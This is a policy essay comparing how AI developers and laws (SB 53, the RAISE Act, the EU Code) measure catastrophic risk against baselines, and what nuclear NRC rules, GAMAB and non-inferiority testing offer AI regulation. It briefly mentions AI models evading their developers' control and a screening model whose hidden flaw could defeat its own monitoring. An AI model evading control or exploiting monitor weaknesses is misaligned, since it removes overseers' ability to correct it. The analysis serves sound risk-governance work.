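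It must then show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider can't always detect them by using the model. Two companies can also achieve the same protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate their own safeguards, and even more so a competitor's.

Finally, the company must show that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. It has to decide what "meaningfully" means, which protections it can reduce, and by how much. For misuse, the added risk depends on the conditions described earlier, such as whether attackers can easily switch to the rival's model. The risk of accidents depends instead on how many people use the unsafe models. If a rival's chatbot gives its users dangerous medical advice, a second company that drops its own protections exposes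 its users to the same danger.

For loss of control, the third step usually fails, because misalignment risks from different companies are nearly additive unless their systems share a flaw. But most of the clauses that Williams and colleagues quote are not limited to misuse. OpenAI's clause, for instance, applies to every area the company tracks, including AI self-improvement, where one danger is that people lose control of the system.

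Doubts about the three steps also compound. If a company is 80% confident in each step and the possible errors are independent, it should be only about 51% confident that all three are right. Bias could make its conclusions less reliable still, since a company may overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors'.

### Contribution in Californian and New York law

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The law applies the same test to misuse and misalignment.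 New York's RAISE Act also uses the phrase "materially contribute".

A model can contribute to more risk than it adds, because some attackers who use it would have succeeded without it. Suppose attackers who rely on Larkfield's model account for 0.10 percentage points of the 0.54% yearly risk of a biological attack, and 0.06 of those points come from attackers who would otherwise have succeeded with a rival's model. Larkfield's model then increases the risk by 0.04 points, as before, but the chance that it contributes to a catastrophe is 0.10%. Adding the 0.03% for misalignment gives 0.07 points if Larkfield counts increases and 0.13 if it counts contributions. Only the first total is within its 0.1% budget.

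A company's release can also increase the risk of disaster even if its own model plays no part. For example, Larkfield's release might push a competitor to cut corners, and the competitor's model might then cause a disaster.

Courts have dealt with similar problems. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without it. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every mine liable for failing to protect its workers. Williams and colleagues think AI companies that weaken safeguards because of a rival may face a similar legal risk, particularly if they had already recognised the danger.

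SB 53 sets a baseline through an exception. A developer need not count the risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Repeating a fact from a textbook therefore doesn't count against a chatbot, but providing a fact that people could otherwise get only from a rival's chatbot does. This is a no-AI baseline for information, though it includes the textbooks and websites available today rather than those of a past year.

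The law doesn't define "materially", and it sets no maximum for catastrophic risk. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage such risks, but leaves them to choose their own thresholds. A regulator would have to add a limit to use the law as a risk budget.

SB 53 also defines severity differently from company policies. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic gives "catastrophic risk" its plain meaning, with examples such as existential threats, and addresses the Californian definition in separate documents. An attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but probably not under either company's policy, so a developer may need one estimate for its policy and another for the law.

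### The European Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to a risk budget. Companies that sign it must set acceptance criteria for each major risk they identify, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These criteria are usually tiers of model capability. Before going ahead, a company must determine that each risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and that the overall risk is also acceptable.

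The Code covers the risk that stems from the model after safeguards. It doesn't limit the total risk in the world, and its acceptance criteria don't depend on showing that the model increases risk beyond what rivals' models pose. It requires companies to judge all the risks together, but each company chooses its own criteria, and the Code provides no formula for combining the risks. A company that defines its tiers by capability would need to convert them to a common unit before adding them.

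It is partly unsettled whether companies may count competitors' models in the baseline. Williams and colleagues read the Code as allowing comparison with open models when a company decides how well to protect its weights from theft. That reading makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one anyone can download. Williams and colleagues are less sure whether companies may use the same comparison for safety measures such as filters.

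OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the Californian law and the Code. It covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, neither of which is a tracked category in the *Preparedness Framework*. Legal requirements have thus led OpenAI to assess misalignment and misuse in a single document, but the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach.

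### No common standard

The documents differ in both what they measure and the baseline they use:

| Document | What the test measures | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | Increase in users' chance of causing a catastrophe | AI models of 2023, for the novel-weapons threshold only |
| Anthropic, sabotage | Whether AI commits acts that raise the odds of catastrophe | None |
| OpenAI, biology | Increase in what novices can do | Tools of 2021, or rivals' models when adjusting safeguards |
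| Google DeepMind, security | Capability beyond that of other models | Publicly available models with weaker security |
| Meta | Whether an attack would occur without the model | The present world without that model |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Contribution to a harm | In California, non-AI sources of the same information |
| EU Code | Risk from the model, for each threat and overall | None, except open models for security |

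None of these policies or laws limits total risk, including background risk. Anthropic's policy comes closest, since a high level of risk across the industry can trigger extra analysis, but the policy doesn't cap that level.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use baselines inconsistently and treats the comparability of their risk figures as an unsolved problem. The table suggests that agreeing on a baseline year would not be enough to make the figures comparable. If two developers both used the tools of 2021 as their baseline, but one reported its contribution to attacks and the other reported the increase in the probability of attacks, their figures would still measure different quantities.

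Anthropic thinks that outside bodies should eventually judge developers' safety arguments, and that countries should harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Countries would have to harmonise their baselines too, because otherwise a model could pass in a country that includes other AI models in the baseline and fail, on the same evidence, in one that excludes them.

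## How older industries limit an increase and a total together

Nuclear regulators have long had to limit both increases in risk and total risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, considers both how much a change to a plant adds to the risk of an accident and how high the plant's total risk already is. In its safety goals and radiation limits, the NRC also compares the danger from a plant with dangers people face anyway. In European transport, a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones.

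### A plant change under Regulatory Guide 1.174

Suppose the owner of a reactor wants to test a backup pump every six months instead of every three. This saves money, but a pump tested less often is more likely to be broken when it's needed. If the change affects the terms of the plant's licence, the owner must apply to the NRC. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes how the owner can support the application with risk estimates. The guide isn't binding, so the owner can make the case in another way.

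The estimates come from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the failures that could lead to an accident and how often each combination would occur. One result is the core damage frequency, how often per year of operation an accident would damage the reactor's fuel. Another is the large early release frequency, how often an accident would release radioactive material before emergency measures could protect people nearby. The NRC uses the first as a stand-in for a person's risk of dying of cancer years later, and the second for the risk of dying soon after the accident.

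The owner estimates both frequencies with and without the change. The NRC compares the increases, and sometimes the totals, with these guidelines:

| Increase in core damage | Increase in large early releases | Condition on the plant's total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 0.1 | No calculation required |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Below 100 for core damage and 10 for releases |
| Above 10 | Above 1 | NRC would not normally consider the change |

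All figures are events per million reactor-years. The change must satisfy the guidelines for both core damage and releases, and a clear decrease in risk always satisfies them.

Suppose the plant's core damage frequency is 60 and the new pump schedule adds 4, while its release frequency is 5 and the schedule adds 0.3. Both increases fall in the middle row and both totals are below their limits, so the NRC would consider the change. It would not consider the same change at a plant with a core damage frequency of 200. If a different schedule added 0.5 to core damage frequency and almost nothing to release frequency, the NRC would consider it at either plant, but would want the second plant's owner to concentrate on reducing risk. The NRC would normally reject a change that added 20 to core damage frequency at either plant.

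Plant owners can often estimate a small increase in risk without knowing the total precisely. The NRC expects fewer uncertainties in the risk model to matter when owners estimate only the increase, because a modification may affect only part of the plant. The same is true of misuse uplift when an AI developer estimates it directly.

The boundaries are approximate, and the NRC examines an application more closely as its figures approach them. The figures address only one of five principles. The plant must still comply with regulations, keep several layers of protection and maintain its safety margins, and the owner must monitor the effects of the change. The NRC could therefore reject an application with a small calculated risk because the change would leave the plant too dependent on one safeguard.

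### What the plant's total includes

Each change is measured against the current plant, including all earlier changes. This resembles comparing each AI model with the developer's last one, which can hide accumulated risk. If the plant started at 60 and its owner made 45 changes that each added 0.9, every change would fall in the top row, but the total would exceed 100. The NRC guards against this by tracking the cumulative effect of changes. It also discourages further increases, even small ones, if a plant's total appears to be well above the limit.

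The plant's total covers only accidents at that plant. A site without a reactor has no risk of core damage, so the total is also the increase over a world without the plant. The AI counterpart is therefore the sum of misuse uplift and misalignment probability for all of a company's systems, measured against a world without them. This sum excludes the background risk of attacks by people who never use AI.

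Larkfield's regulator could copy this arrangement. The middle row of the NRC's table covers increases between a hundredth and a tenth of the limit on the total. With a limit of 0.1% a year, an upgrade that added between 0.001 and 0.01 percentage points would be allowed only if the company's total stayed within the limit. Larkfield's total is 0.07%. If each upgrade added 0.008 points, counting misuse and misalignment together, the first three would pass and the fourth would fail, because it would bring the total to 0.102%. All four would pass if the regulator compared each model only with the previous one.

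Larkfield's limit is a hundred times looser than the NRC's guideline of 0.001% a year for large early releases. Neither limit caps the risk from a whole industry. A hundred reactors with independent risks, each just within the guideline for core damage, would together have about a 1% chance of a core-damage accident each year.

### Adding fires to earthquakes

A failed pump, a fire, a flood or an earthquake can all damage a reactor's core, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies its guidelines to the sum of these risks. It says that adding the average estimates is mathematically correct because the hazards are independent. This is a close precedent for adding the risks from misuse and misalignment, which also lead to the same kind of harm in different ways.

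The NRC warns that the estimates may not be equally realistic. Analysts usually study the largest risks in detail and make cautious assumptions about the rest. Suppose a detailed study puts the risk from equipment failures at 30 per million reactor-years, and a rough, cautious one puts the risk from fires at 50. The total is 80, but it would fall to 50 if a better study cut the fire estimate to 20. The NRC therefore wants owners to explain which estimates are probably too high or too low. Larkfield's two teams could likewise each report an average estimate and any known bias.

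Owners can also combine several changes in one application, so that improvements offset increases in risk. But the NRC does not want them to offset an increase in risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a reduction in risk from unlikely events, such as earthquakes. A similar rule for AI might exclude the training method in the earlier example. That method lowered the sum by reducing misalignment risk, but it increased the risk of misuse, the more likely route to catastrophe.

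The NRC also looks for common causes of failure, which could disable several protections at once. A developer would create one if it used the same model to answer customers and to screen those customers' requests for danger. A hidden flaw in that model could raise both of Larkfield's figures.

### A thousandth of the risk people already face

The limits on a plant's total come from safety goals that the NRC adopted in 1986. Under these goals, the risk to people near a plant of dying promptly in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of dying of cancer because of the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes. According to an NRC staff paper, the policy influenced later regulations but was not a regulation.

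About 20% of Americans are expected to die of solid cancers, which exclude blood cancers such as leukaemia. A thousandth of that is 0.02%, or one person in 5,000 over a lifetime. The NRC then had to convert limits on deaths into limits on accidents, which engineers can estimate for a particular plant. AI regulators have no comparable way to convert a limit on deaths into a limit on what a model can do.

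Without reactors there would be no reactor accidents, so a limit set at 0.1% of that baseline would be zero. The NRC's safety goals instead compare deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from other accidents. A regulator could treat misalignment in the same way, by comparing all catastrophic harm from AI with all catastrophic harm from other causes. Suppose the world has a 2% chance each year of a catastrophe unrelated to AI that kills at least 10,000 people. A limit of one thousandth of that chance would be 0.002 percentage points, and Larkfield's sum of 0.07 would be 35 times the limit.

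A limit set as a share of background risk rises when the world becomes more dangerous. If deaths from other accidents doubled, the permitted risk from reactors would double too. The nuclear industry can't raise its own limit by having more accidents, because the limit is based only on other kinds of accidents. An AI limit of this kind would similarly need to be based on the risk that would exist without AI, so that dangerous AI releases couldn't raise it.

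### Radiation on top of the natural background

The public radiation limit is a fixed cap on how much a licensed operation may add to a person's radiation dose. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Dose limits for individual members of the public* sets the cap at 1 millisievert a year, excluding natural background radiation and the person's own medical treatment. A millisievert is a unit of dose that reflects radiation's effect on the body. If people in one town receive 2 millisieverts a year from rocks and cosmic rays, and people in another receive 5, a plant near either town may add up to 1 millisievert a year.

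That is easy to justify if harm rises in proportion to dose, because an extra millisievert then adds the same risk in both towns. The NRC has long assumed this in its linear no-threshold model, where even the smallest dose carries some risk. If harm began only above a certain dose, the effect of an extra millisievert would depend on how much radiation people already received.

Misalignment fits the linear case fairly well if systems fail independently, but misuse doesn't, because attackers can substitute one model for another. A regulator could exclude the background from either limit, but for misuse it would still have to specify which other models count as background.

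The limit applies to each licensee, so a person exposed by two operations could in principle receive more than 1 millisievert. The NRC can impose stricter limits on a licensee to control the collective dose, which is the sum of the doses to everyone affected. It can also let an operation expose people to as much as 5 millisieverts a year, but the operator must first show why it needs the higher limit, for how long, and how it will keep doses down. By contrast, AI companies' clauses about competitors depend on what another developer has released.

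Regulators can calculate or measure a radiation dose much more easily than the deaths it causes. In a 2026 proposal to revise its radiation rules, the NRC explains that the high normal rate of cancer hides any extra cases from very low doses. Scientists therefore extrapolate from people who received higher doses, including survivors of the atomic bombs. An AI regulator could likewise limit what a model can do instead of the harm it causes, but it has no past AI catastrophes to extrapolate from.

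US operators have also had to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", even below the limit. In July, the NRC (2026) proposed replacing this requirement while keeping the dose limits for workers and the public. It argues that the requirement is subjective and that operators have often applied it without a reasonable stopping point. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, the proposal keeps the linear model. A similar requirement for AI would give Larkfield a reason to make cheap repairs even when it is within its budget.

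### At least as safe as the existing system

European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"). Williams and colleagues describe it as requiring that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Like the related principle "globally at least equivalent", it allows a reduction in one risk to offset an increase in another.

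Suppose an old metro line has three deaths a year from collisions and two from falls onto the track. A new line expected to have one death from collisions and three from falls would pass, because the total drops from five to four. A regulator could similarly approve a new AI model with a higher misalignment risk than the old one if its misuse risk were lower by at least as much.

Because GAMAB allows no overall increase, risk can't gradually increase through a series of replacements. Firm A's earlier upgrade, which added 0.12 percentage points in total, would fail this test. But this protection depends on the old system leaving service, which a developer can't ensure once it has published a model's weights.

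The principle also requires an existing system to compare against. A railway can compare a new signalling system with the old one, but a company's first powerful AI model may have no predecessor. Compared with a world without AI, any misalignment risk is an increase. Using a rival's model as the existing system would let the company pass, but the company would be adding a second model instead of replacing the first.

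Other industries rarely use competitors as the baseline. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They do find similar reasoning in biosecurity, where people may consider the added risk from one more laboratory relatively low if several already work with the same virus. That reasoning makes sense for theft of the virus but not for accidents, as Krueger's example of two careless laboratories showed. Biological research also has much stricter oversight than AI.

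### Non-inferiority testing in AI safety cases

Safety cases for AI often use a similar comparison. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often have no certain correct answers to test a system against, so they compare it with people or older software and argue that it is "no worse than baseline". Safety cases in nuclear power and rail traditionally start from a detailed specification and a list of known hazards.

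A non-inferiority test puts such a comparison into statistical form. Before the test, the developer chooses a margin, which is the largest increase in failures it would accept. The new system passes if the data rule out any larger increase. In symbols, let *p*<sub>new</sub> and *p*<sub>old</sub> be the failure rates and *δ* the margin. The system passes if

$$\text{upper confidence limit of } (p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}) < \delta.$$

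Suppose a government wants to use AI to evaluate bids for contracts. Human evaluators misjudge 10% of bids and the AI misjudges 10.5%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to 1.8 percentage points. The AI passes a non-inferiority test if the margin is 2 points but fails if it is 1 point, even though the best estimate of the difference is only 0.5. Unlike an equivalence test, this test doesn't check whether the AI might be much better, since nobody would object to that.

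A pass shows only that the AI is not much worse than the evaluators, whose own 10% error rate might be unacceptable. Lee and colleagues point out that the systems used for comparison were often never formally certified. Small shortfalls can also add up when each new system is tested against the one before it. If each of five successive systems is 1.5 points worse than its predecessor, all five could pass with a 2-point margin in large enough trials, but the fifth would be 7.5 points worse than the human evaluators. Testing every system against the original evaluators would prevent this.

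A risk budget works like the margin in a non-inferiority test. Larkfield has to show that the world with its systems is no more than 0.1 percentage points worse than the world without them. GAMAB sets the margin at zero and uses the existing system as the baseline. Non-inferiority testing can also show that a new model misbehaves no more often in tests than the last one, but this doesn't establish the new model's probability of causing a catastrophe if the old model's is unknown.

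### Firm baselines and moving ones

Even nuclear baselines are stated more precisely than they are known. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the industry's risk studies, compares Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. The first calculations put the chance of an accident at Watts Bar at about 13 times that at Sequoyah, but later ones put it at only twice. A similar 6.5-fold change could raise the example plant's core damage frequency from 60 to 390, well above the limit of 100. The group also reports that a backup shutdown system at some plants proved much less reliable than estimated.

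Still, nuclear engineers can correct such errors because pumps, valves and backup systems fail often enough to produce data. AI developers can collect some comparable evidence, such as how often their filters miss dangerous requests, but they can't observe the rate of catastrophes this way. If the true yearly risk of a biological attack is 0.5%, the chance of 20 years without one is 90%. If the risk is 0.05%, the chance is 99%. Twenty years without an attack would therefore do little to show which estimate is right.

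The owner of a nuclear plant also controls most of what determines the plant's risk. A competitor's new reactor elsewhere doesn't change how reliable the plant's pumps are, but a rival's new AI model can change a company's misuse figure when it is measured against the present world, as firm B's did for firm A. Attackers also adapt to an AI company's safeguards, whereas earthquakes don't adapt to a plant's.

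A risk estimate made when an AI system is released can go out of date without any decision by the company that made the estimate. The NRC requires a nuclear plant's risk model to match the plant as built and operated at a particular time. For AI, Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a system's abilities only after training it, and that a company using another firm's model may not control when that model changes.

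An AI regulator could still adopt the NRC's method of adding different hazards, its paired limits on each change and on the total, and its tracking of earlier changes. It could also compare a new industry's harm with harm from everything else, which is the idea behind the safety goals. It would have less reason to adopt the NRC's exact thresholds or to trust a result close to a threshold. The NRC allows only small increases because of uncertainty and because new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry, and both reasons apply more strongly to AI.
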